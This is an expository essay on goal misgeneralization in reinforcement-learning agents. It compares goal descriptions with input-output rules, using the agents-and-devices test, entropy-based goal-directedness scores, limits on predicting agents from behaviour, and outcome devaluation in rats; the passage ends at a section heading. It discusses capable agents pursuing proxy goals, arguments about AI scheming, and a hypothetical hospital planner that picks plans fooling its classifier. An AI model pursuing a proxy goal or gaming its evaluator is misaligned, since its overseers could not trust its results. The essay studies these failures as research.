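# Does saying that a trained agent has a goal predict more than describing how its behaviour extrapolates?

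## What a goal description could predict that an input-output rule would not

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. It might steer a character through a video game or operate a computer for someone. Engineers train agents and rarely write out their behaviour by hand. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for some of them, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Training produces a policy, which is a function from what the agent observes (and remembers) to what it does.

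Agents can fail in situations unlike the ones they trained on, a difference researchers call distribution shift. Some lose their competence and, for example, walk into a corner and stay there. Others keep all their skill but go to the wrong place. People naturally say that an agent of this second kind has a goal, but not the one its designers had in mind. Its behaviour can also be described without mentioning a goal, as the output on unfamiliar inputs of a function that training shaped on familiar ones. Both descriptions fit once the failure has happened. They differ, if at all, in whether the goal description would have helped someone predict the failure or what the agent does next.

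### The failure and its usual definition

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) defined goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent trained on a reward R shows it when, in a changed environment, the agent earns little of R because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". This different reward is a proxy goal, which coincided with the intended goal in training but differs from it in the new environment. They distinguished this from capability failure, in which the agent's behaviour serves no identifiable target, such as when it gets stuck.

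Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tightened the definition by requiring that the agent also be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that a little further tuning would make it perform the task. Otherwise the failure counts as one of capability. They say explicitly that the goal need not exist anywhere inside the system. A goal is "consistent with" a model's behaviour if the model performs the corresponding task well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses much the same two conditions, a wrong goal and intact capability.

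The two kinds of failure are harder to distinguish than their definitions suggest. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of agents that generate targets and then pursue them, points out that evaluating a target takes capability, because the evaluation depends on whether and how the agent could reach it. An agent may therefore pursue an unreachable target because it lacks the capability to evaluate the target well.

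A goal description, as the term is used here, predicts an agent's actions from a target, what the agent can detect, and what it can do. A rule description predicts them from a mapping of inputs to actions, extended to new inputs, with no target named. Neither description specifies how the agent chooses its actions. A model-based agent computes them from a model of what leads to what, as a driver works out a route from a map, while a model-free agent relies on stored values or tendencies that past reward has built up. A goal description can fit either kind. A model-free agent trained in enough different mazes may head for the exit of a new one so reliably that "it seeks the exit" is the best prediction anyone has.

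### Why a complete policy leaves a goal nothing to add

Someone who knows the agent's whole policy knows what it will do for every possible observation and memory. They can already predict its response in every setting, familiar or not, so adding that it seeks the exit changes none of their predictions.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer who knows a person's policy perfectly could work out what the person wants. They split the policy π into a reward function R, which specifies what the person values, and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour, so that p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. A trivial planner, for example, ignores R and always outputs π. An agent that walks to the exit might therefore value exits and choose well,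 or it might disvalue exits and always choose the worst action by its own values. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not favour the first reading, because the reversed pair of planner and reward is about as simple and some degenerate pairs are simpler.

But nobody who tests a trained agent knows this much. Anyone with a neural network's weights can compute its output on a given input, but there are far too many inputs to try. The tester has seen the agent in some settings and must predict its behaviour in others, so it makes sense to ask how much better a goal description predicts behaviour that wasn't used to choose it than the best rule description of similar complexity does. That margin is the goal's extra predictive value.

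Whether a goal description predicts more depends on what it is compared with. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a score for how much better we can predict an agent's choices by assuming it optimises a utility function than by guessing at random. A mouse that turns towards the cheese four times in five scores 0.19 (in natural-log units), and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a two-way choice. They exclude the trivial solution of inventing a utility function that rewards exactly what the policy does. But beating random guessing doesn't show that a goal description beats an input-output rule, since a mouse with the fixed rule "turn towards the smell" would also score 0.69. The score also covers only the situations in which someone measures it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a "true" goal might still predict behaviour after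 a distribution shift where a spurious one no longer does, but they leave the idea to future work.

### The intentional stance

The idea that a goal is worth attributing when it helps with prediction comes from the philosophy of mind. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we work from what it is made of and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Against a chess player, this strategy narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a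 dozen.

Dennett saw that the strategy of predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires can succeed too easily. Someone could describe a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and would correctly predict that it stays put. Dennett rejects this description because it adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the desire to fit. The same objection can be made to a goal that researchers attribute to an agent after watching it fail.

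He also imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, and argues that they would still miss something objective. A stockbroker who orders 500 shares could have dialled with different finger movements and spoken in a different voice, and the market would have responded in the same way. Only someone who sees the order as an order sees what all those movements have in common. He may well be right, but his point is about understanding, and it doesn't show that the intentional stance predicts any better than the Martians' physics. The part of the example that applies to trained agents is the pattern of many possible movements leading to one result. A goal description specifies the result more tightly than the movements, while a simple rule description tends to do the reverse.

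A goal on its own, however, predicts nothing. Saying that an agent seeks the exit predicts which way it will move only if we also say where it takes the exit to be and which moves it can make. Dennett's default is to assume that the agent has learned the relevant truths its experience has made available. This works well for people and dogs, but it is often unclear what a neural network detects. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad, and notes that observers are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of AI systems. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that every system in their framework has at least one interpretation, possibly trivial, on which it acts optimally towards some goal in some environment it "believes" itself to be in. There are usually many such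 interpretations, and each specifies the goal and the believed environment together.

Knowing an agent's goal, and that the agent is competent, may not be enough to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise good outcomes and has learned the effects of both exactly. Doctors now want to use it on patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that agree on everything observed so far. In one, with blood pressure fixed, treatment 1 works for four patients in five and treatment 0 for one in five. In the other, treatment 1 works for two in five and treatment 0 for four in five. An observer who cannot tell which model the system uses cannot predict its choice, even if they know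 its goal exactly. In other cases the observed behaviour does rule out some actions, more readily when the new condition was already common in the old data.

### Three candidate predictions

Where, then, would someone armed with a goal description expect something that someone armed with a rule would not?

A goal description and an input-output rule can predict different behaviour when an agent meets a new obstacle. In a detour test, experimenters block or alter the usual route and watch whether the agent reaches the same target another way. If the agent can detect the obstacle and get round it, the goal description predicts that it will reach the target, perhaps by a path it has never taken. A rule that links familiar sights to familiar steps either predicts the old steps or makes no definite prediction.

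A goal description could also predict replanning, which means forming a new sequence of actions towards the same target after circumstances change, such as when someone moves the agent or a door shuts halfway through the task. Recovery alone is limited evidence of replanning, because a policy with a good step stored for every position will recover from a shove without planning anything. The informative cases are those where the step that used to be right at a given position has become wrong.

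The last candidate prediction, arguably the most distinctive, is that one proxy goal should predict behaviour across unrelated shifts. An experimenter infers a target from one failure, then changes largely unrelated features, such as the colours, the layout and the starting point, and checks whether the same target predicts the behaviour each time. If it does, one short statement replaces many separate rules, but if every shift requires a new goal, the goals only label results already observed.

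### An agent whose exit was always to the east

An invented case shows how these predictions can differ, and how easily they can agree. An agent trains in a rectangular room. It always starts at the centre, and the exit is always five steps away, in the middle of the east wall. By the end of training, the agent walks straight to the exit every time. Three descriptions fit this behaviour perfectly: the agent seeks the exit, it seeks the east wall, or it steps east.

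Suppose the agent can see the whole room, tell compass directions and walk round obstacles. The experimenters run three tests. In the first, they put a barrier across the room between the agent and the east wall, with a gap only at the northern end. In the second, they lift the agent three squares north partway through its walk. In the third, they mirror the map, which moves the exit to the west wall and leaves the start where it was.

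| Test | "Seeks the exit" | "Seeks the east wall" | "Steps east" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked path | Passes through the gap, then turns back south to the exit | Passes through the gap, then goes straight on to the wall, north of the exit | Stops at the barrier |
| Displacement | Works its way south-east to the exit | Goes straight east to the wall, north of the exit | Goes straight east to the wall, north of the exit |
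| Mirrored map | Walks west to the exit | Walks east to a blank wall | Walks east to a blank wall |

If the agent arrived at a blank stretch of wall in both the displacement and mirrored-map tests, that would not be enough to conclude that it had learned the wrong goal. The rule "steps east" contains no target and predicts the same two walks. Mirroring the map is a good way to separate one goal from another, but it does not separate a goal from a rule here, and only the barrier test gives three different results.

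The barrier test is not decisive, because a defender of rules can amend the rule. "Step east, and if that is impossible, step north" also takes the agent through the gap and on to the wall. If the gap is moved to the southern end, the amended rule predicts that the agent will end up in the northern corner, while the goal description predicts that it will go south. The defender can amend the rule again, but each amendment makes it more complex and comes only after the result it accommodates. With enough amendments, the rule becomes "take whatever steps lead round the barrier to the east wall", which is equivalent to the goal description.

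Someone who defends the goal description can adjust it just as freely. If we don't assume that the agent can see the exit, "it seeks the exit, and takes the exit to be in the east" predicts that it will walk to the blank wall in the mirrored room. If the beliefs attributed to the agent can be changed after the tests, the goal description can fit any result in all three.

### Whether goals are more than a summary

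Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization is a natural category because it "has distinct causes and poses distinct problems". They say it arises when training is varied enough to produce robust skills and a proxy tracks the reward during training but not afterwards. The problem is that a skilled agent with the wrong objective can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an inept agent can only cause accidents. They admit that their formal definition, which compares the probability of a behaviour under goals with its probability under goal-free policies, is impractical in large environments.

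This is a reasonable case for studying skilled failures separately. It does not show that naming the goal improves prediction, since one could sort failures into coherent and incoherent ones without naming any target. Shah and colleagues concede that the goal misgeneralization lens does not predict in advance which goal training will produce. *grokking the intentional stance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that a goal model that remains accurate in new settings needs further assumptions about the agent's architecture and the solutions its training favours. If one shift reveals the agent's target, the category can still offer a prediction of what the agent will do under the next shift.

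The opposing view has its best-known statement in Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They are attacking an argument that AI systems will probably learn to scheme against their makers because so many different goals would lead them to. One version of that argument, they say, depends on goal realism, the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental and come before behaviour. They prefer goal reductionism, on which talk of goals is "just a way of categorizing certain patterns of behavior". A network learns a collection of heuristics that different contexts set off, and people may or may not find it handy to sum them up with a goal. (On another forum, Belrose later described this section as a fallback, needed only by readers who still accept the reasoning that the essay attacks first.)

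Belrose and Pope describe a hospital planning system with an explicit objective. A language model proposes many surgical plans, a classifier estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. As the number of proposals grows, Belrose and Pope expect the system to pick plans that merely fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than increasingly ingenious ways of avoiding lawsuits. If they are right, even an objective written explicitly in the code may be a poor guide to what the whole system does.

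One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay called its attempt to do away with goals "terrible greedy reductionism". A reductionist could also reduce goals to internal mechanisms instead of behaviour. Belrose and Pope anticipate this in a footnote, and reply that an agent's goal cannot change without a change in its behaviour in some possible scenario. Goals could still help predict behaviour even if this reply is right. If two different goals always lead to different behaviour in some scenario, an experimenter can look for that scenario. And a summary of behaviour that stays accurate in cases nobody used to write it is predictive, whatever goals reduce to.

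Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score for it only reflects how well some formal model fits the system. They ask whether a mouse that goes for the cheese is after this piece, any piece, or an end to hunger. And in a maze with no cheese, random wandering looks the same as seeking cheese. These are real difficulties for anyone trying to identify a system's one true goal. They matter less when comparing how well two stated descriptions fit new behaviour, provided that someone has settled beforehand which cheese counts as the goal.

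### What a fair test needs

Behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists four: full observability, an agent that maximises its utility optimally, perfect generalisation to new environments, and an observer free to design those environments. Trained agents seldom maximise utility optimally or generalise perfectly, and an agent that has just failed under a distribution shift is unlikely to do the latter. Comparing a goal description with an input-output rule requires weaker assumptions.

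Before the test, the experimenter has to specify the goal in enough detail to settle what would count as reaching it, and also specify what the agent can detect. Otherwise, whatever the east-exit agent reaches can be called its goal afterwards. The experimenter also has to name a reasonable rival rule. It shows little if the goal description predicts better than an assumption of random action, or better than "steps east" when "steps east, else north" was an obvious alternative of similar complexity. The goal description and the rule also have to predict different behaviour in the test itself. On the mirrored map, the wall-seeking goal and the rule predict the same behaviour, which an experimenter might not notice without writing down the rule's prediction.

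Finally, the experimenter has to check the agent's ability, because an agent that stops at the barrier may have no target, or may have one and be unable to get round. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a remedy from Everitt and colleagues, who first estimate in controlled settings what an agent can do and then work out the best behaviour possible with just those abilities. A modest version for the east-exit agent would be to put the same barrier in a room where other evidence already shows where the agent is heading. If the agent walks round the barrier there but stops at it in the original test, that is some evidence against the goal. If it stops both times, the experimenter has learned about its navigation but very little about its target.

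## Scoring goals against rules in gridworlds: the agents-and-devices test

Comparing a goal with a rule fairly requires stating both and scoring them on the same behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to do this in a gridworld, a simulated map of squares on which an object moves one square at a time. From the object's moves, an observer calculates the probability that it is an "agent", described by the goal it optimises for, rather than a "device", described by a rule that maps inputs to outputs.

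The probability in the agents-and-devices test depends on how well each kind of description works for a particular observer. It doesn't establish what the object really is. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. For a thermostat, the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, the part of a Go-playing program that can pick moves without searching ahead, is entirely reactive, yet "it wants to win at Go" is a far simpler description than a list of its weights.

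### Two likelihoods and Bayes' rule

The map contains walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta), and the object can move up, down, left or right. The goal side of the comparison has four candidate goals, one per balloon, each with a prior weight of 1/4. For each balloon, the observer uses the full map to work out which moves are optimal from every square. The observer then assumes that the object makes an optimal move with some fixed probability and otherwise picks among the remaining moves at random. Nobody knows this probability, so the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1. For T moves, k of them optimal, the likelihood under one goal is:

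(product of 1/m over the optimal moves) × (product of 1/(A − m) over the other moves) × 1/(T + 1) × 1/(T choose k)

Here A is the number of available actions, m is the number of optimal actions at that move, and "T choose k" is the number of ways to pick k moves out of T. The likelihood of the goal description, G, is the sum of the individual goals' likelihoods, each weighted by 1/4.

A device sees much less. Its context consists of its own last move and the kind of square that lies ahead in that direction: wall, empty, or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 contexts, and a deterministic rule assigns one action to each, so there are more than 10¹⁴ possible rules. To allow for noise, the calculation gives every context its own unknown probabilities for the four actions and again averages over all values. If the object was in a context n times and took the available actions n₁, n₂, … times,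 that context contributes:

(A − 1)! × n₁! × n₂! × … / (n + A − 1)!

The likelihood of the device description, D, is the product of the contributions from all the contexts. With equal prior probabilities for the two descriptions, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the object is an agent as G / (G + D).

Both likelihoods can be read as a series of predictions, because each is the product of the probabilities that the description would have given to every move, given the moves before it. Fitting the whole path in hindsight therefore doesn't raise a description's likelihood.

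### Ten moves towards one balloon

Suppose the object makes ten moves, and each is the only optimal move towards the magenta balloon. Under that goal, the probability that the next move is optimal starts at 1/2 and rises after each optimal move, to 2/3, then 3/4, and finally 10/11 for the tenth move. The product of these ten probabilities is 1/11. With the prior weight of 1/4, the likelihood of the ten moves is (1/4)(1/11), or about 0.023. This example ignores the other three goals, which would add a little.

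Now suppose that all ten moves were the same action in the same context, as they would be in a long straight corridor. Under the device description, the first move has a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6, and so on up to 10/13 for the tenth. The product is 6/(11 × 12 × 13), about 0.0035, and the probability that the system is an agent is about 0.87.

If the ten moves instead cover five contexts, each visited twice with the same action both times, every context contributes a factor of 1/4 × 2/5, or 0.1, to the device likelihood. The device likelihood then falls to 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. The goal likelihood is still 0.023, so the probability that the system is an agent exceeds 0.999.

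Varied situations favour the goal description because, once a goal is assumed, the observer only has to learn how reliably the object acts on it, and what they learn in one context carries over to the next. With a rule table, the observer has to learn the object's action separately for every context, starting each time from an uninformed guess.

The difference is even larger for later behaviour. Suppose the object makes ten more optimal moves towards the same balloon. After updating on the first ten moves, the goal description assigns the next ten a joint probability of 11/21, about 0.52. The rule table assigns them about 0.002 if they repeat the same five contexts with the same actions, and 0.00001 again if they fall in five new contexts.

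Orseau and colleagues tried the method on six paths they made the object follow. They reported each likelihood as a negative logarithm, so a lower score means a better prediction, and a gap of 2.3 means that one description made the path ten times as likely as the other did. When the object went straight to the magenta balloon, the goal description scored 11.3 and the device description 18.2. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the goal description scored 37.5 and the device description 18.0. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, the method still classified it as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. Neither description predicted a path of a hundred random moves well, and the method gave a probability of 0.08 that the object was an agent.

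On another path, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards the green one. With a single fixed goal, the goal description scored 92.1, worse than the device description's 64.5. Allowing occasional changes of goal lowered its score to 30.3, much better than the device description's. This allowance is reasonable, since people do change their minds, and it worsens the score only slightly on paths where the goal stays the same. But it is still an amendment to the goal description, and a defender of rules might amend a rule in the same way.

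### Four scripted paths

Langosco and colleagues based their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this method. The definition requires that the policy get low reward in the new environment and that its paths there be more probable, on average, under the mixture of goals than under the mixture of devices. The observer can then use Bayes' rule again to infer which goals best fit those paths.

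They tested the definition on a 20-by-20 gridworld in which any accessible square could be the goal. The devices' only input was again what was directly ahead, which could be an empty square, a wall, the start or the goal.

| Path | What the script did | Goal score | Device score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | Took the shortest path to the usual goal square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
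| Goal misgeneralization | Took the shortest path to the usual square although the goal had moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Moved at random, unless it crossed a memorised route and followed that | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust behaviour | Took the shortest path to the goal wherever it was | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The scores are negative logarithms, as before. The main text presents these paths as the behaviour of four kinds of policy, but according to the appendix, the researchers generated them all from shortest paths and random walks. They designed the misgeneralizing path to resemble what they had seen from agents they trained in mazes, but did not score any trained network with this method. The method can evidently tell a shortest path from a random walk, but a trained network that is skilled in some places and confused in others would be a harder case.

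The definition also doesn't require a policy to pursue the same goal in every episode. It scores each path against the whole mixture of goals, so a policy that walked straight to a different random square in every episode would count as misgeneralizing its goal, although no single goal would predict where it went next. To test whether one goal predicts behaviour across several changes, an experimenter should carry the probabilities inferred from the first test into the second, as in the calculation for the ten further moves above.

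Langosco and colleagues give several reasons why the method does not scale. A useful prior over objectives is hard to define, and the computation soon becomes intractable as environments grow. The observer also has to know how an agent with each candidate goal would behave. Training a new agent for every possible reward function is one way to find out, but they call this intractable in practice. Systems made of several agents are also hard to classify as either agents or devices.

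*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that takes less computation. It compares how likely a policy is to arise from picking a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it with how likely it is to arise from picking a policy at random. A classifier trained on examples of both kinds can estimate the ratio of these probabilities. In random environments with ten states, the most useful feature for the classifier was whether the policy chose actions that left the agent in the same state. The method is much easier to apply, and Xu and Rivera also tried a version of it on a language model. But the ratio doesn't identify a target, so it cannot predict where an agent will go, and it compares the policy only with random ones.

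### How the choice of rules affects the verdict

The straight corridor shows a possible weakness in the method. The object made the same move ten times and the probability of an agent was 0.87, yet "always go east" predicts those moves just as well as any goal. The device class includes this rule but gives it no special weight over anything else the object might have done in that context. Suppose the observer treated the four rules "always go north", "always go east" and so on like the four goals, with a prior weight of 1/4 each and one unknown error rate. "Always go east" would then have a likelihood of (1/4)(1/11), the same as the goal, and the same ten moves would give a probability of one half for an agent.

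The devices also have very little information. In both gridworld studies, the goal description uses the complete map, while a device's only inputs are its last move and the square ahead. It can't follow the rule "go towards the top right corner", because it has no input for its position. If it were also given the direction of the next step on the shortest path to the balloon, the rule "step that way" would make the same predictions as the goal description everywhere. One could fairly object that computing this input already requires planning. Whether to allow it depends on what the agent can sense. A mouse in an open field may smell which way the cheese lies, but the smell may not lead it round a wall.

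The result also depends on which goals are included in the comparison. One of the six original paths came from an object that turned whenever it met a wall, and the device description scored better than the agent description, 20.1 to 45.6. Orseau and colleagues note that someone might be tempted to say the object wants to avoid walls, but the only goals included were the four balloons.

One way to try to avoid these choices is to admit every computable rule. Orseau and colleagues consider a universal prior, which gives each rule a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits when written as a program. One such program is an interpreter that contains a planner, takes a goal as input and outputs the planner's moves. If the interpreter takes c bits, any goal that takes b bits to state corresponds to a rule of about b + c bits. So if goals have the same kind of prior, the odds in favour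 of an agent can never exceed 2ᶜ to 1, however long anyone watches.

The interpreter bound limits the goal's total advantage over an unlimited period, but it still allows a large advantage early on. Ten moves with four options each carry only 20 bits of information, so if a planner takes several hundred bits to write down, the bound makes no practical difference to an experimenter who has seen ten moves and wants to predict the next ten. It matters much more to someone with a huge record of behaviour, from which a flexible enough rule could have learned the same pattern.

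A universal prior is not computable, so Orseau and colleagues also discuss a version that penalises programs for running time. This version penalises devices for the computation used in planning but does not penalise agents for it, so almost anything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the penalty for the length of the goal. The observer chooses the size of that correction, and in a close case it could determine whether the system is classified as an agent or a device.

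A more basic objection comes from McGregor and colleagues, who prove that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and beliefs. They construct such a combination by assuming the system believes that any departure from what it actually does would make success impossible. They call this result, in a sense, a "no-go theorem", and say that it poses a challenge for the approach of Orseau and colleagues. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents in this way, even in principle.

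The gridworld method avoids such contrived goals by allowing only a short list of goals on a known map, so its result applies only to that list. This limit seems acceptable here, because an experimenter who has named a goal and a rule before the test can find out which predicted the moves better without settling whether the object is truly an agent.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues do without a device class. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, starts from a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. An agent might pursue that utility well or badly, so for every average level of utility it could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts the agent's actual choices and compare it with a uniform guess. The score is the agent's average, over its behaviour, of:

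the sum over its decisions of [log p(action) − log(1/A)]

Here p(action) is the probability that the chosen policy gives to the action taken, and A is again the number of available actions. For the mouse that turns towards the cheese four times in five, the most random policy with the same success rate has an average log probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. A coin toss has an average of −0.69, and the difference between the two is the mouse's score of 0.19.

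The score is attractive partly because doubling every utility leaves it unchanged and it is always zero for outcomes that the agent cannot affect. When the goal is unknown, researchers can also compute a score by searching a class of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a small grid with a cliff along one edge, widening the rewarded region from one square to as many as four. The optimal policy's score for the real reward fell, because doing well had become easier and was weaker evidence of optimisation. The score from the search stayed higher, because the policy headed for the nearest rewarded squares, and a utility function that valued only those squares fitted it better than the reward it was optimal for.

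In the ten-move example, however, the score is 10 × ln 4, or about 13.9, whether the object walked down a corridor or passed through five different contexts. A uniform guess predicts both equally badly, so the score doesn't reflect the difference that raised the probability that the object is an agent from 0.87 to more than 0.999. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets the same score as one that always finds it.

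The choice of variables can change the result completely. If utilities can depend on the agent's own actions, a utility function can again trivially reward whatever the policy does. A language model's actions are the text it writes, so measuring its goal-directedness towards that text would reveal little. Two nearly identical policies can also receive very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment.

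*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* did test a trained network in a gridworld, but it has a similar gap because it did not score a rule. It compares the moves of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, with optimal moves on maps written out as text. Rotating, reflecting or transposing the maps, or swapping the start and the goal, produced no significant change in performance, which is evidence against simple rules such as "prefer going right". When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model collected it in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The goal of reaching the exit does not explain this pattern, but either a second goal or a rule about keys could.

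### Objections to measuring goals at all

Rajcic and Søgaard use hypothetical examples to argue against MacDermott and colleagues. In one, a stone craves cheese but cannot move, so its best possible behaviour is the same as any other. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, so random movement is as good as optimal movement. They accept in a footnote that the score is zero when there is no cheese to find. But zero is then also the highest score any behaviour could get, so they conclude that every behaviour is equally directed at the missing cheese.

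These seem like weak objections to a predictive comparison. If every action serves a goal equally well, knowing the goal doesn't help predict which action the agent will take, so a score of zero is correct and the experimenter needs a different test.

Their example of two mice presents a more serious problem. Both mice want the same cheese, and each can respond to what the other does. If one moves away from the cheese, it might be bluffing or it might have a poor sense of smell. To predict what a cheese-seeking mouse would do, the observer has to know what that mouse expects its rival to do, which depends on what the rival expects of it. The standard methods for such problems become exponentially harder to apply as the number of possible decisions grows. An agent in this situation can therefore have a definite goal even if the observer can't derive a prediction from it.

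Looking inside the system may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. That may be too strong. Separately trained networks can store the same function in different arrangements, so the classifiers' failure does not show that the information is missing. Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that such measurements may be useful where their assumptions hold.

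### How far past behaviour constrains new choices

As in the example of the medical AI, we can know an agent's goal and still be unable to predict its next choice. Bellot and colleagues calculate how much an observer can infer from past behaviour about an agent that maximises a known utility and has learned the true effects of its actions in its old environment. They define the preference gap between two actions as how much better the agent expects one to turn out than the other. The observer can rule out an action only if some other action has a positive gap over it in every world model the agent might have learned.

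In the simplest case, where the outcome is success or failure and the agent has no other information, their condition reduces to a sum. Suppose the change consists of fixing some variable at a value z. The observer can rule out action B in favour of action A only if

P(z and success, under A) + P(z and failure, under B) > 1

where both probabilities come from the old environment. Neither can be larger than the probability of z itself, so z must have been present more than half the time, averaged over the two actions. In the medical example, the relevant blood pressure occurred in only 40% of cases. No pattern of successes and failures could have satisfied the condition. The smallest possible gaps were −0.4 for treatment 1 over treatment 0 and −0.8 the other way round, so the observer could rule out neither treatment.

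Proxy goals make prediction harder still. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own notion of health, which is met at least 90% of the time when the official measure indicates health. The two lower limits then fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer doesn't know how the two notions are related, both limits fall to −1, which is no constraint. Someone who knows what reward an agent trained on but not which proxy it learned is in this position.

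These limits do not favour rule descriptions, because a rule fitted to the old environment also needs some assumption about how it extends to the new one. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can predict the agent's behaviour more precisely after also seeing it in environments where experimenters fixed some of the relevant variables. But if everyone knows only that part of the environment has changed, and not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any action.

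## Outcome devaluation in rats, people and reinforcement learners

Someone who only watches an agent is limited to the variation in its old environment, but an experimenter can change one thing and leave everything else alone. Outcome devaluation changes how much the agent wants what it has been working for. Experimenters train an animal to perform an action for a reward, make the reward worthless to it, and test whether the animal stops before it gets any new feedback on the action. A rat that presses a lever to get food should press less once it no longer wants the food. If the lever simply triggers pressing, the rat should carry on, because nothing about the lever has changed.

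### The procedure and the reason for each step

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the standard version. Hungry rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then devalue the pellets away from the lever. They either let the rats eat their fill in the home cage or follow a meal of pellets with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, they return the rats to the lever and count the presses without delivering any food.

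According to the goal description, the rat presses the lever because it wants pellets and has learned that pressing produces them. According to the rule description, it presses whenever it is in the chamber with the lever. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour during training.

The devaluation has to happen away from the lever because illness straight after a press could punish the pressing itself, and then a rat that followed the rule would also press less. With no lever present, the illness can change how much the rat values the pellets but not the link between the lever and pressing.

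The experimenters withhold food in the test for a similar reason. If pressing still produced the pellets, a rat could learn from the first few that pressing now turns out badly, without having anticipated it. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats learned which lever to press in response to each of several signals. Lithium chloride then put some of them off the sucrose pellets they had been earning, while the others received harmless sodium chloride. With no food in the test, both groups pressed the correct lever about equally often. When pressing produced pellets again, the lithium group pressed less. Someone who ran only the second test could easily have concluded that these rats were pressing for the food.

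Adams and Dickinson introduced the test in *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation* (1981). Their hungry rats earned one kind of pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind for free. Some rats were then made ill to give them an aversion to the earned pellets, and others to give them an aversion to the free ones. In a test without food, the rats averse to the earned pellets pressed less. Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food, so the rule "press less after being ill" does not explain the difference. The rats must have learned something about which food the lever produced.

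A devaluation can also fail without the experimenters noticing. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats and then tested them when they were less hungry. The change in hunger had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had previously eaten the pellets when less hungry. A rat without that experience may keep pressing because it has not learned that the pellets are worth less when it is less hungry. In that case, the experimenter has misjudged what the rat knows, and the rat's persistence is not evidence of a habit.

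### More practice, less sensitivity

In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. After their pellets were devalued, the 100-press rats pressed less than rats whose pellets had kept their value, but the 500-press rats did not. Psychologists call the 500-press rats' behaviour a habit, an action triggered by a cue regardless of its outcome's current value. All the rats had pressed the same kind of lever for the same kind of food, and nobody watching them in training could have told which ones would press less. The goal description correctly predicted the test result for the 100-press rats, and the rule description did so for the 500-press rats.

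The overtraining effect depends on how the rats are trained. Colwill and Rescorla reported in 1985 that rats' actions could remain sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. According to de Wit and colleagues, rats that choose between two responses during training stay sensitive even after long practice. Rats also become less sensitive when food becomes available after a time interval than when it depends on the number of presses. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) notes that not every study has replicated the overtraining effect in animals. Repetition clearly can produce habits in rats, but an experimenter cannot tell from the number of repetitions whether a particular rat has one.

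### Dickinson's two criteria and contingency degradation

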